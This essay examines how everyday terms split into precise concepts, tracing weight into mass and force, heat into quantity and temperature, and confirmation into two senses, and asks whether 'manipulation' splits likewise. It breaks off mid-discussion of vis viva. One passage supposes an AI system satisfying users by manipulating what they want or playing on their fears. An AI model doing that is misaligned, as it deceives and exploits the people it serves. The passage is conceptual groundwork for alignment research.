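# Concept splitting when everyday terms are made precise, from weight and mass to kinds of manipulation

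## What does it mean for an everyday word to split?

A traveller who weighs 82 kilograms on Earth would still be 82 kilograms on the Moon, but would press on a bathroom scale with about a sixth of the force. Everyday English uses "weight" for both quantities, while physicists separate them. Mass, in kilograms, measures how strongly a body resists a change in its motion. Weight, in the usage that the General Conference on Weights and Measures, or CGPM (1901), made official, is the force equal to the body's mass multiplied by the local acceleration due to gravity. That acceleration is about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon, so the traveller weighs about 800 newtons on Earth and about 130 on the Moon. A bathroom scale would show the wrong number of kilograms on the Moon, as the magazine Astronomy (2025) points out. The scale responds to force and converts it into kilograms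 using Earth's gravity.

Concept splitting is the discovery that one term covers two or more distinct properties, each of which needs its own definition. "Manipulation" may be another such term. People use it for objectionable influence that is neither plain force nor honest persuasion, such as that of con artists, controlling partners and some advertisements. These cases may all involve one property, or several that usually occur together, as mass and gravitational force do on Earth. If there are several, "how manipulative was that?" has no single answer, just as "how much does she weigh on the Moon?" has none until the person asking chooses between mass and force.

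### What a split is not

A word can split only if people first assumed that it named one property. "Bank" is merely ambiguous. It means both the side of a river and a place that keeps money, but nobody ever supposed that these were one thing, so telling them apart is not a discovery. For this reason, *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism* (Taylor and Vickers, 2016) leaves mere homonyms out of its list of some twenty terms, from "species" to "memory", for which many scientists or philosophers now accept several meanings.

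Vagueness is different from splitting. No number of hairs marks the point where stubble becomes a beard, but anyone who needs a boundary can stipulate one. Stipulating a boundary does not settle which quantity "weight" refers to. If a lift on the Moon had the notice "no load heavier than 500", the limit would be exact, yet two inspectors could disagree about a crate if one used a balance, which compares masses, and the other a spring scale, which responds to force. A word can be both vague and split, and "manipulation" is certainly vague.

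General terms with subtypes are harder to tell from splits. Poodles and beagles differ in many ways, but they are dogs in the same sense, and what is true of dogs in general stays true once the breeds are distinguished. Mass and gravitational force are not two kinds of weight in this way. They have different units, they cannot be added together, and hardly anything interesting is true of both. Some cases are borderline. Psychologists now distinguish working memory, long-term memory and iconic memory (the very brief trace of something just seen), which, as Taylor and Vickers describe them, depend on different brain systems. Whether they are kinds of memory or separate things under one name depends on how much remains true of memory in general. Manipulation could be borderline too. Lying to people and preying on their fears might be two kinds of one thing, and a list of their differences would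 not settle whether they are.

Some everyday terms refer to nothing. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "vitalistic force" for the impression that people, animals and even cartoon characters are inherently unpredictable, not just unpredictable to an observer who lacks information. He holds that nothing in the world matches this impression. Physicists who made "weight" exact ended up with two real quantities, but anyone who tried the same with vitalistic force would end up with none, though they might well explain why people have the impression. Byrnes suspects that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on vitalistic force, which would put manipulation in a worse position than weight.

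### Carnap's explication

The best-known account of how exact terms replace everyday ones comes from Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher of science. He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague term with a more exact one that serves much the same purposes. He explains it most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

Making a term precise begins with examples, before anyone offers a definition. Someone who wants an exact replacement for "salt" first makes clear that they mean the kitchen sense, not the chemist's wider one, and then proposes "sodium chloride". Brun (2015) stresses in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that ambiguity should be cleared up at this stage, because the new term replaces one use of a word rather than the whole word. This is good advice when people can already tell the uses apart, but when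 a word splits they cannot, and they may notice the second use only when somebody tries to write the definition.

Carnap judged the new term by four requirements, each a matter of degree. It must be similar enough to the old term to be used in most of the same cases, although he allowed considerable differences. It must be exact, with explicit rules of use that connect it to other well-defined terms. It must be fruitful, meaning that scientists can state many general laws with it. It should also be simple, but simplicity matters least. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, treats it as a way of choosing between candidates that meet the other requirements about equally well.

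The requirements can conflict. "Fish" once meant, roughly, any animal that lives in water, so whales counted as fish. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower term for cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life. The new term is less similar to the old one, since it excludes whales and seals, but it is more fruitful, because the animals it covers have far more in common with one another than water-dwelling animals do.

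Carnap's other main example is warmth. "Warm" sorts things into classes, "warmer" puts them in order, and temperature gives each of them a number. The number usually matches what people feel, but not always. Carnap imagines entering a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows the same temperature or even a slightly lower one. People then say they were wrong about the room rather than give up temperature. Carnap also considers a version of temperature closer to ordinary use, on which two bodies have the same temperature whenever nobody can feel a difference. Scientists could have adopted it, but it would have made both their measurements and their laws more complicated.

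The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that a procedure of this kind changes the subject instead of solving problems about everyday concepts. Philosophers still debate this objection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*. Carnap replied that many of these problems come from the looseness of everyday language and disappear along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes the exchange. Carnap seems to be right about warmth, since few people miss the old verdicts about the heated room. Strawson's objection is stronger for a moral word. A researcher could define manipulation as the number of false statements per conversation and measure it exactly, but if people object to manipulation for some other reason, the researcher has measured the wrong thing.

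### When one word needs two replacements

The four requirements don't guarantee a single best replacement for an everyday concept. Carnap remarks that zoologists could have defined an equally exact term that kept whales and seals among the fish. Brun makes the general point that, because the old concept is inexact, no replacement is uniquely correct, and several may be more or less adequate. Often the replacements compete and one drops out. Splitting begins when people find that they need two of them side by side.

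This happened to Carnap with the word "confirm", which scientists use when evidence supports a hypothesis. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability afterwards. Then "E confirms H" has two exact replacements:

- *absolute confirmation*: P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold, say 0.9, so that H is likely to be true;
- *incremental confirmation*: P(H | E) is greater than P(H), so that E has added to the support for H, however unlikely H may remain.

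A medical test shows how much these differ. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for one healthy person in a hundred. Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill and test positive, and 999 are healthy and test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive is ill is 100 in 1,099, or about 9%. A positive result incrementally confirms illness, since it raises the probability from 0.1% to about 9%, but it does not absolutely confirm it, since 9% is still low. The result absolutely confirms that the person is healthy, since the probability of that is about 91%, even though it is evidence against good health.

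Confusing incremental with absolute confirmation leads to absurd conclusions, as the philosopher Carl Hempel found in 1945. In a simple version of the argument, a wet street confirms the statement "the street is wet and the next coin toss will land heads", because it makes half of the statement certain. The argument then assumes that whatever confirms a statement also confirms anything that follows from it. So a wet street confirms that the next toss will land heads, and by the same steps anything confirms anything. The first step holds only for incremental confirmation, and the second only for absolute confirmation. Carnap removed the paradox by distinguishing the two, though he had not kept them apart in some parts of his book's first edition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

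"Stability", applied to ecosystems, is a messier example, and Justus describes two exact replacements for it. The first comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is some distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. The second, which ecologists calculate from field data, is the average total biomass of the species in a community divided by the standard deviation of that total over time. A community could meet the first definition and still score low on the second if the weather kept disturbing it. The first is more useful to theorists because it connects ecology to a developed branch of mathematics. It is of little use to field ecologists because, strictly speaking, they would have to watch the system indefinitely to apply it.

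### A test for distinct components

These cases suggest, as a working test, that two components of an everyday term are distinct if each can vary while the other stays fixed, and if separating them makes it possible to state laws or rules that the single term cannot express.

Mass and gravitational force meet both conditions. A stone taken to the Moon keeps its mass, but the gravitational force on it changes. A six-kilogram stone on the Moon has more mass than a one-kilogram stone on Earth, though the force on each is about the same. Mass and gravitational force also play different roles in physical laws. An astronaut on the Moon can hold up a crate with a sixth of the force needed on Earth, but needs just as much force as on Earth to bring it to a given speed in a given time. With only the old word, one would have to say that the crate has become lighter and also that it has not.

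Independent variation between two properties is not enough to show that a word has split. Being unmarried and being a man vary independently, but "bachelor" is still a single concept that requires both. Manipulation might likewise be a single concept with several conditions.

The second half of the test can also hold where the first fails in practice. Nobody can change a stone's mass while keeping its weight fixed at one spot on Earth, because the two are strictly proportional there. Physicists still gain by separating them, because "At a given place, weight is proportional to mass" is a law that experiments could have refuted. With one word for both quantities, the law would become "weight is proportional to weight". Something similar can happen with human behaviour. If every advertisement in a data set that contained a lie also hid its purpose, no analysis of those data could separate the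 effects of lying from those of hiding the purpose. A regulator might still want two rules, one requiring corrections of false statements and the other requiring advertisers to disclose their aims. The case for two components would then rest on the usefulness of the rules, and it would be weaker than the case for mass and force until somebody found or made an advertisement that did one without the other.

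### The candidate parts of manipulation

Manipulation has four candidate components. Bypassing reason means influencing someone in a way that does not work through their capacity to deliberate. Exploiting vulnerabilities means influencing someone by using a known weakness in their thinking, emotions or circumstances. In covert influence, the influencer hides their aim or method from the target. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. A swindler who courts a lonely widower under a false name to get at his savings does at least three of these at once, which may be partly why people think of manipulation as one thing.

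AI developers need to know what "manipulation" covers because of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. An AI system that can change what people want could satisfy them by changing their wants. Developers who want to train against this or test for it must first decide what counts as manipulation. Checking for false statements isn't enough, because a model that never states a falsehood may still play on a user's fears. A ban on all influence would rule out too much, since, as Byrnes observes, even plain true information can change what a person wants.

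Byrnes also compares manipulation to everyday ideas about the physical world, many of which correspond, if imperfectly, to concepts that physicists can define exactly. He asks whether anyone can find such a counterpart for manipulation, and currently guesses that there is none, or at least none that would help with the technical problem of alignment.

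## How did weight come apart into mass and force?

For more than three thousand years people weighed things with a beam balance. A balance measures mass, but Browne points out in *The pre-Newtonian meaning of the word “weight”* that until Newton's time everyone called this weight. They also used the word for the force with which a load presses down. Galili and Tseitlin (2010), in *Excurse to the History of Weight Concept*, trace the first definition of weight by an instrument to Euclid, who defined it as the heaviness of one thing compared with another on a balance.

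A balance could never have revealed the difference between mass and the force of gravity. Suppose a merchant puts grain of mass m₁ in one pan and brass weights of mass m₂ in the other. If the arms are equally long, the beam is level when m₁g = m₂g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity at that spot. Because g is the same for both pans, it cancels and leaves m₁ = m₂. On the Moon, both forces would shrink to a sixth and the beam would stay level.

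Unlike a two-pan balance, a spring scale gives a reading that changes wherever g changes, because the spring stretches until its pull equals mg. A pendulum's swing also depends on g. A pendulum of length L takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to make one small swing and return, so it swings more slowly where gravity is weaker. Pendulum clocks, which the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens invented in the 1650s, were a very sensitive test of this because a tiny error in each swing adds up over a day.

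In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock to Cayenne, in South America, about five degrees north of the equator. It lost about two and a half minutes a day compared with Paris, and he had to shorten the pendulum by about three millimetres to correct it. A pendulum clock's rate varies with the square root of gravity, so this 0.17% loss meant that gravity at Cayenne had to be about 0.35% weaker than in Paris, slightly more than the true difference.

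Gravity at sea level varies by only about half a percent between the equator and the poles. The Earth's rotation alone accounts for a difference of about 0.35% (Figueiredo, 2014, *Do we really need the weight force?*), and most of the rest comes from the bulge at the equator. A spring scale that was accurate at the North Pole would show a 70-kilogram person as 69.6 kilograms at the equator. Gravitational force changed while mass stayed the same, but the change was so small that nobody buying grain would have noticed, and it took a clock to detect it. One word can evidently cover two quantities for millennia without causing trouble, so people getting by with the single word "manipulation" is weak evidence that it names a single property.

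Medieval scholars had already tried to divide weight, but they drew the wrong distinction. They knew that falling bodies speed up and believed that a body's speed in falling depends on its weight, so they concluded that it must somehow grow heavier on the way down. Galili and Tseitlin describe how they distinguished a constant still weight, *pondus*, from an accidental weight, *gravitas*, which increased during the fall. In Newton's physics, a constant force is enough to keep a body speeding up, so its weight doesn't need to grow with speed.

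### Newton's quantity of matter

Browne credits the astronomer Johannes Kepler with beginning the distinction between weight and mass, and Newton with completing it. In *De gravitatione*, an undated manuscript from before his main work, Newton still defined body as "that which fills space" and measured the amount of it by volume. Biener and Smeenk, in *Cotes' Queries*, call this his geometrical conception of matter. He calculated a body's quantity of motion from its speed and size, where a modern physicist would use its speed and mass.

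The main work was Newton's *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (1687), usually known as the *Principia*. It begins by defining quantity of matter, which Newton also called "mass", as density and volume taken together. If air becomes twice as dense and fills twice the volume, there is four times as much matter. The definition looks circular to modern readers, who define density as mass divided by volume. Newton's translator, C. R. Leedham-Green, comments that Newton wanted to make readers comfortable with the idea, and that nobody can define mass adequately in Newton's physics without the laws of motion. In practice Newton relied on Definition 3, which makes a body's inertia, its resistance to any change in its motion, proportional to its mass.

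Newton defined weight separately from mass, as a body's tendency to move towards the centre of the Earth, measured by the force needed to stop it falling. He then stated that weight is proportional to mass and to the local strength of gravity, or W = mg in modern notation. Where gravity is half as strong, a body with a third of the mass weighs a sixth as much.

This rule would say very little if people could find a body's mass only by weighing it. Newton needed a way to compare mass with weight, and a pendulum provides one, because weight pulls the bob back towards its lowest point while inertia slows its response. Replacing g with W/m in the pendulum formula gives T = 2π√(mL/W), and so

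m = WT² / (4π²L).

If two bobs have the same weight and hang on threads of the same length, any difference in mass will make one swing more slowly.

Newton hung two identical round wooden boxes on threads 11 feet long. He filled one with wood and fixed an equal weight of gold inside the other. Because the boxes were identical, the air resisted both equally. He set them swinging side by side, and they kept time with each other for a long while. He did the same with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. Biener and Smeenk give the precision as one part in a thousand. To that accuracy, equal weights of all nine materials had equal masses, and Newton generalised the result to all bodies in Proposition 6 of Book III.

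Richer had found that weight changes from place to place, though nothing suggests that the amount of matter in a pendulum bob changes on a sea voyage. Newton found that at any one place the ratio of weight to mass is the same for every material he tried. He could therefore explain both why the two quantities were distinct and why merchants had never needed to distinguish them.

### Cotes's two globes

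"Quantity of matter" itself soon turned out to have two meanings. In 1712 Roger Cotes, the Cambridge mathematician who was editing the *Principia*'s second edition, objected to Newton's proof that empty space must exist. Newton had argued that if matter filled all space, air would contain as much matter as an equal volume of gold, and gold could not sink through it. Cotes asked him to imagine two globes of the same size, both completely full of matter, and suggested that God could have given them different amounts of inertia. The globes would then contain equal quantities of matter as measured by the space they filled, but unequal quantities as measured by their resistance to force.

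Newton at first missed the point. He replied that inertia is proportional to quantity of matter and that a body without pores cannot be compressed, so in completely full spaces inertia must be proportional to volume. Cotes answered that this followed only if the smallest particles of matter all had the same inertia for their size, and he did not see how anyone could prove that by reasoning or infer it from experiments. Newton gave way, and in the second edition he argued only that there must be a vacuum if all solid particles have the same density. In draft definitions from about 1716, he described body as whatever people can move and touch and feel resisting them, and he no longer mentioned filling space.

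Biener and Smeenk argue that Cotes's objection threatened the case for universal gravitation as well as the case for the vacuum. If volume defines quantity of matter, the pendulum experiments no longer show that weight is proportional to quantity of matter, and a step in the argument for universal gravitation fails. Physicists kept inertia as the measure of quantity of matter because the laws of motion depend on it, and those laws would work even for particles with no volume.

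Cotes discovered this by checking a proof in which Newton had used one term in two ways. There was no equivalent of Richer's clock to separate filled space from inertia, because nobody could measure how much space a body's matter would fill if every pore were removed.

### Weight splits again

Newton's definition of weight also failed to distinguish the pull of gravity on a body from the force needed to hold the body up. The two are almost exactly equal for someone standing still on the ground, but they can be very different for someone who is accelerating. The small difference on the ground comes from the Earth's rotation, which the figures below ignore.

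On Earth, gravity pulls on a person with a mass of 70 kilograms with a force of 70 × 9.8 = 686 newtons, and a scale under their feet registers the same force. On the Moon, the pull and the scale reading are both about a sixth as large.

If the person and the scale are in a lift on Earth that is accelerating upwards at 2 metres per second squared, gravity has not changed, but the floor must speed the person up as well as support them. If N is the upward force from the scale and a is the upward acceleration, Newton's second law gives N − mg = ma, so N = m(g + a) = 70 × 11.8 = 826 newtons. A bathroom scale would show 84 kilograms. Once the lift reaches a steady speed, a is zero and the reading returns to normal.

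Gravity is still strong in a space station 400 kilometres up. It weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, and that distance is about 6,371 kilometres at the surface and 6,771 at the station. So g at the station is 9.8 × (6,371/6,771)², or about 8.68 metres per second squared, and gravity pulls on the person with a force of about 608 newtons. But the person and the station are falling around the Earth together, so nothing presses the person against the scale, and it reads zero.

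| Situation of a 70 kg person | Gravitational force | Scale reading |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on Earth | 686 N | 686 N |
| Standing on the Moon | 113 N | 113 N |
| In a lift accelerating upwards at 2 m/s² | 686 N | 826 N |
| In a lift accelerating downwards at 2 m/s² | 686 N | 546 N |
| In orbit at 400 km | 608 N | 0 N |
| In deep space, in a rocket accelerating at 9.8 m/s² | almost 0 N | 686 N |

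The mass is 70 kilograms in every row. In the lift, the scale reading changes while the gravitational force stays the same. Moving from the ground to the rocket would remove the gravitational force but leave the scale reading the same. By the test in the previous section, the scale reading and the gravitational force are therefore two quantities, connected by the law N = m(g + a).

Huygens came close to this conclusion in 1659. He imagined a man on the rim of a huge turning wheel, holding a lead ball on a string, and argued that the ball would strain outwards just as a hanging ball strains downwards. Galili and Tseitlin think he could have separated weight from gravity at this point, but he did not have Newton's laws. Physicists later dealt with such cases by calling the gravitational force "true weight" and the scale reading "apparent weight".

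Albert Einstein made it harder to defend the view that a scale reading is a mere appearance of something else. He imagined a physicist in a closed box watching a weight on a spring. If the spring stretches, a rope may be accelerating the box upwards, or the planet's gravity may have grown stronger, and no measurement inside the box could settle which. Everyone can measure the scale reading and agree on it, but how it is divided between gravity and acceleration depends on who is describing the situation. In 1928 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach concluded that physics needed three concepts: inertial mass, gravitational mass and weight.

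The official definition dates from 1901, before this second split, and the CGPM delegates who adopted it did not consider what someone in orbit weighs. They defined weight as a force to end confusion over a word "used sometimes for mass, sometimes for mechanical force". They also confirmed the kilogram as the unit of mass and adopted 9.80665 metres per second squared as the standard acceleration due to gravity.

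The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a later definition in *SI Units* that does cover that case. The weight of a body in a particular reference frame is the force that would give it the local acceleration of free fall in that frame. If an astronaut lets go of a pen, it floats beside them, so free-fall acceleration in the station's frame is zero, and so is the astronaut's weight. A pen released in the rising lift accelerates towards the floor at 11.8 metres per second squared, so the passenger weighs 826 newtons. Weight defined this way matches the scale reading. But in a plainer explanation for the public, NIST describes weight as a measure of the force of gravity on a body "or the force needed to support it". For the astronaut, the force of gravity is 608 newtons and the force needed for support is zero.

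### Which weight should schools teach?

Physics teachers still disagree about which quantity to call weight. The gravitational definition is the pull of gravity on a body, while the operational definition is the result of weighing, or the force a body exerts on its support. In *Weight and gravity* (1993), Galili found widespread confusion about the two concepts among high school students and trainee teachers, and only a small fraction of introductory textbooks presented weight in the way the results seemed to support. In *Weight versus gravitational force* (2001), Galili argued for replacing the gravitational definition with the operational one.

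The main argument for the operational definition is that it fits what people feel. Figueiredo observes that when someone bounces on their toes on a bathroom scale, the reading jumps about although gravity has hardly changed. The gravitational definition also makes "weightless" a misleading word for astronauts. Students taught this definition often suppose that gravity does not reach a spacecraft, and are surprised to hear that it is only 12% weaker at 400 kilometres than on the ground. Distinguishing "true" from "apparent" weight does not seem to help much, since Galili and Kaplan found in *Students' operations with the weight concept* that most students on an advanced physics course had a poor grasp of both terms.

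The operational definition has awkward cases too. A scale on the bottom of a swimming pool registers nothing from a swimmer floating above it, yet few people would call the swimmer weightless in the way an astronaut is. Presumably this is why Galili and Tseitlin specify "standard" weighing, but then someone must decide which conditions are standard. Figueiredo would accept the operational definition but also suggests that physicists could drop the word "weight", because they can describe every case with mass, gravitational force and contact force.

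*Teaching Weight-Gravity and Gravitation in Middle School*, by Galili and two colleagues, reports a classroom trial of the two definitions with 486 fourteen-year-olds. The three groups learned the gravitational definition, a simple version of the operational definition, or an extended version of it. In questionnaires and interviews, pupils taught the operational definition were significantly less likely to believe that space causes weightlessness, that weight is an unchanging property of a body, or that heavier objects fall faster. *The Impact Of An Operational Definition Of The Weight Concept* (Stein and Galili, 2015) also found an advantage for the operational definition.

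Part of this advantage may come from the definition itself, since a pupil who has learned that weight is the result of weighing is unlikely to call it unchanging. The improvement on falling objects is more impressive, because the operational definition does not mention how fast things fall. Galili worked on both studies and had long favoured the operational definition, so a trial by teachers with no preference would be useful. Both sides already agree about the forces, so even a perfect trial could show only which use of the word confuses pupils less.

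### One mass or two?

Mass can also be split into two concepts, at least in theory. Inertial mass, m_i, is a body's resistance to acceleration, as in F = m_i a. Gravitational mass, m_g, determines how strongly gravity pulls on the body, as in F = G m_g M/r², where M is the mass of the Earth, r is the distance from its centre and G is a constant. A beam balance compares gravitational masses. Inertial masses can be compared by pushing two trolleys to see which is harder to get moving.

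Nothing in the definitions makes the two equal. Electric charge determines how strongly an electric field pulls on a body, and it has no fixed relation to the body's inertia. Gravitational mass could have been like charge. Combining the two equations gives the acceleration of a falling body:

a = (m₉/mᵢ) × GM/r².

If the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass were larger for gold than for wood, gold would fall faster. Newton's pendulum experiments were, in effect, an early test of this, and showed that the ratio was the same for nine materials to about one part in a thousand. The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös and his colleagues later reached a precision of five parts in a billion.

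*MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) reports the most precise test so far, which used a satellite to compare two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, as they orbited the Earth. One was made of a platinum alloy and the other of a titanium alloy. Electrostatic forces held the cylinders in position, so if one had tended to fall faster than the other, keeping it in place would have taken a slightly different force. A second pair, both of platinum alloy, served as a check on the instrument. The difference in acceleration between platinum and titanium, as a fraction of the acceleration itself, was −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a statistical uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a systematic uncertainty of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is consistent with zero.

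A newer test is much less precise but uses single atoms instead of lumps of metal. *In-orbit Test of the Weak Equivalence Principle with Atom Interferometry* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how lasers on the China Space Station were used over 280 days to compare how two kinds of rubidium atom fell. The fractional difference was (−3.1 ± 4.6) × 10⁻⁷, again consistent with zero.

Newton's physics does not explain why gravitational and inertial mass are equal, whereas general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, makes their equality part of its foundations. In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time, and a body in free fall follows a path that does not depend on what it is made of, so the theory needs no gravitational mass separate from the inertial one. Einstein called the two *wesensgleich*, "the same in essence", as Leedham-Green notes. Physicists had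 distinguished the two quantities without ever seeing them vary independently, and a better theory then removed the distinction. Defining two components of a term such as "manipulation" separately therefore does not guarantee that they will ever be found to vary independently, or that later theorists will go on treating them as two.

Experimenters still need both definitions, because they cannot test whether the two masses are equal without distinguishing them. They also have reason to keep testing, because some attempts to reconcile gravity with quantum physics involve extremely weak new forces that would make different materials fall at slightly different rates, according to Touboul and colleagues. Future missions could improve the precision of these tests to between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁷, according to *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025). If a mission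 found a difference in the rates, physicists would have to decide whether they had discovered a new force or a second kind of mass.

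## How were heat and the force of a moving body divided?

The Accademia del Cimento, a small group of experimenters who worked in Florence between 1657 and 1667, was the first to study heat systematically. The group had good thermometers because Grand Duke Ferdinand II of Tuscany, one of its two founders, had invented a sealed alcohol thermometer much like modern ones. On the scale they preferred for the weather, ice melted at 13.5 degrees and the alcohol usually reached about 40 in the summer sun, according to Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento*.

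The Florentines had thermometers, but they had one concept where physicists now have two. *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) summarises a study of the group's work by Carey and her fellow psychologist Marianne Wiser. The Florentines wrote of a body's "degree of heat", which in some passages must mean its temperature and in others the amount of heat in it. These are different types of quantity. If someone mixes a cup of water at 80°F with a cup at 100°F, the amounts of heat add, but the temperatures average to 90°F. The Florentines did not measure the two separately or ask how one depends on the other.

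Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, describes a 1667 experiment that shows what the group missed. To find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", they tipped molten tin into water and measured how much the water warmed. But the rise depends on the amounts of tin and water as well as on how hot the tin is, so twice as much tin would have seemed to have a higher degree of heat. A century later, chemists used much the same procedure to measure amounts of heat. The group's work on freezing has a similar gap. *An Account of a Book*, an early review of the group's book, praises its tables of how much various liquids swelled as they froze and when each change happened, but mentions no figure for the heat that the liquids lost.

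The Florentines had a single concept of heat, rather than separate concepts of heat and temperature that they believed always rise and fall together. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, explain that people with two concepts use them to explain different things and hold some belief, true or false, about how they are related. In the Florentine theory, "heat" was both what people feel as hotness and what makes water boil, and no law connected the two. The Florentines could think about amounts of heat, but they did not treat the amount as something different from what the thermometer showed. When a thermometer in sunlight stopped rising, they explained that "it is getting just as much heat as is escaping", as Fenby reports.

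In a letter to Carey, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) asked how anyone who had thought about mixing could have stayed confused about heat and temperature, since everyone knows that a little cold water hardly changes the temperature of a lot of hot water. Part of the answer may be that people can predict the result of mixing water with water without distinguishing the two. One litre at 90 degrees and nine litres at 10 degrees settle at (1 × 90 + 9 × 10)/10 = 18 degrees, and the calculation needs only volumes and thermometer readings. McCarthy could fairly reply that litres multiplied by degrees is already an amount of heat. But nobody has to notice this until they mix two different liquids and the formula gives the wrong answer.

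### Black's mixtures

Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, worked on heat at the University of Glasgow between 1756 and 1766. His lectures started from a fact that only thermometers could have revealed, which is that metal, wood, feathers and water left long enough in the same unheated room all give the same reading. The Dutch professor Herman Boerhaave had inferred from this that equal volumes of these materials must hold equal amounts of heat. Black objected that Boerhaave had confused the quantity of heat in a body with the heat's strength or intensity, which is what a thermometer shows.

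Black's evidence came from an experiment that Boerhaave had suggested. In the 1720s the instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit had mixed water and mercury at different temperatures. Black put the result into round numbers, using water at 100 degrees and an equal volume of mercury at 150. If Boerhaave were right, the mixture would settle halfway, at 125. Others believed that heat is proportional to the quantity of matter. Mercury is more than 13 times as dense as water, so on their view the mixture would settle at about 146.

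The mixture actually settles at 120. The heat lost by the mercury has passed to the water, so the same amount of heat changes the temperature of mercury by 30 degrees and that of an equal volume of water by only 20. If the water starts at 150 and the mercury at 100, the mixture settles at 130, and the two changes are the same size as before. A mixture of three measures of mercury and two of water does settle halfway between the starting temperatures, whichever is hotter. Black concluded that mercury has less "capacity" for heat than water, two-thirds as much by volume on these figures. Modern measurements put it at less than half, so the mixture of equal volumes in the first case should really settle at about 116, which is stronger evidence against Boerhaave's view.

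Black assumed that no heat was created or destroyed in the mixing. Someone with only the Florentine concept would have to say that 30 degrees of heat left the mercury and only 20 reached the water, and could not explain the missing 10. Once heat and temperature are separate, the heat lost by the mercury can equal the heat gained by the water, even though their temperatures change by different amounts. Fenby notes that most people who studied heat at the time took its conservation for granted, whether they thought it was a fluid or a motion of particles. Black leaned towards a fluid but emphasised that he could measure heat without knowing what it was.

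### Melting ice

Most people then believed that ice at its melting point needs only a little more heat to turn into water. Black replied that if this were true, the first warm day of spring would melt the winter's snow within minutes and cause terrible floods. But snow takes weeks to melt, and ice in an ice-house lasts all summer. The ice absorbs heat the whole time, as anyone can feel by holding a piece, but the water that drips from it is no warmer than the ice.

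Black measured this hidden or "latent" heat in several ways. In one experiment, he hung up equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. If the water warmed by 14°F in an hour and the ice took ten hours to melt, then melting took as much heat as warming the same mass of water by 140°F. In another, he put ice into an equal quantity of water at 176°F and ended up with water that was about to freeze. The hot water had cooled by 144 degrees, and all the heat it gave up went into melting the ice. By Fenby's figures, Black's average was within about 2% of the modern value.

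Temperature can also change when almost no heat goes in or out. Fahrenheit had found that still water in a small glass globe can stay liquid several degrees below freezing. When he shook the globe, some of the water froze and the thermometer jumped to 32°F. Black realised that the freezing water was releasing its latent heat. So a body can take in heat while its temperature stays the same, and its temperature can rise while it takes in none. This independent variation shows that heat and temperature are distinct components.

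Physicists now write the relation between heat and temperature as

Q = mcΔT,

where Q is the heat that a body takes in, m is its mass, ΔT is the rise in its temperature, and c is its specific heat capacity, the amount of heat that warms one kilogram of the material by one degree. For water c is about 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius, and for mercury about 140. The formula does not apply while something is melting. Then Q = mL, where L, the latent heat, is about 334,000 joules per kilogram for ice.

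### What "hot" means now

In everyday English, "hot" mostly refers to temperature, but "heat" can mean either a temperature or an amount. People mean an amount when they say that a stove gives out a lot of heat, while newspapers that write of "a heat of 90 degrees" mean a temperature. The physicist Mark Zemansky, who taught thermodynamics for four decades, blamed such newspapers for his students' confusion of the two. A cup of tea at 80°C is hotter than a bath at 40°C, but the bath would warm a room far more. In a room at 20°C, a quarter-litre cup of tea gives off 0.25 × 4,200 × 60 = 63,000 joules as it cools, while a 100-litre bath gives off 100 × 4,200 × 20 = 8.4 million joules.

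How hot something feels is a third quantity, as Carnap's example of the heated room showed. It depends partly on the material. After a winter night outdoors, metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature because it draws heat out of the hand faster. Norsen (2010) argues in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that the first thermometers were meant to measure felt warmth, and that people formed the concept of temperature only when the readings began to conflict with their sensations. In 1615, for example, Galileo's friend Sagredo used a thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. On this view, people had already separated felt warmth from the rest of the everyday idea of warmth before Black divided what remained.

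Scientists have not settled on one use of "heat" either. Buyse, in *Heat*, distinguishes two scientific senses: the part of a body's energy that changes with its temperature, and the transfer of energy from a hotter body to a colder one. Q in the formula is heat in the second sense. A bath does not contain heat in that sense, although Black would have said that it contains heat.

### Two measures of force

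Seventeenth-century philosophers also argued about the "force" of a moving body, meaning roughly whatever a cannonball has in flight and loses when it hits a wall. René Descartes wrote in 1644 that the universe always contains the same total "quantity of motion", which he calculated by multiplying each body's size by its speed. With mass in place of size, this is mv. In 1686 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that the correct measure of force was mv², which he later called *vis viva*, or "living force".

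The two measures, mv and mv², often agree about which of two bodies has more force. If two cannonballs have the same mass, the faster one has more force by either measure. But a 2-kilogram ball at 1 metre per second and a 1-kilogram ball at 2 metres per second both have an mv of 2, while mv² is 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

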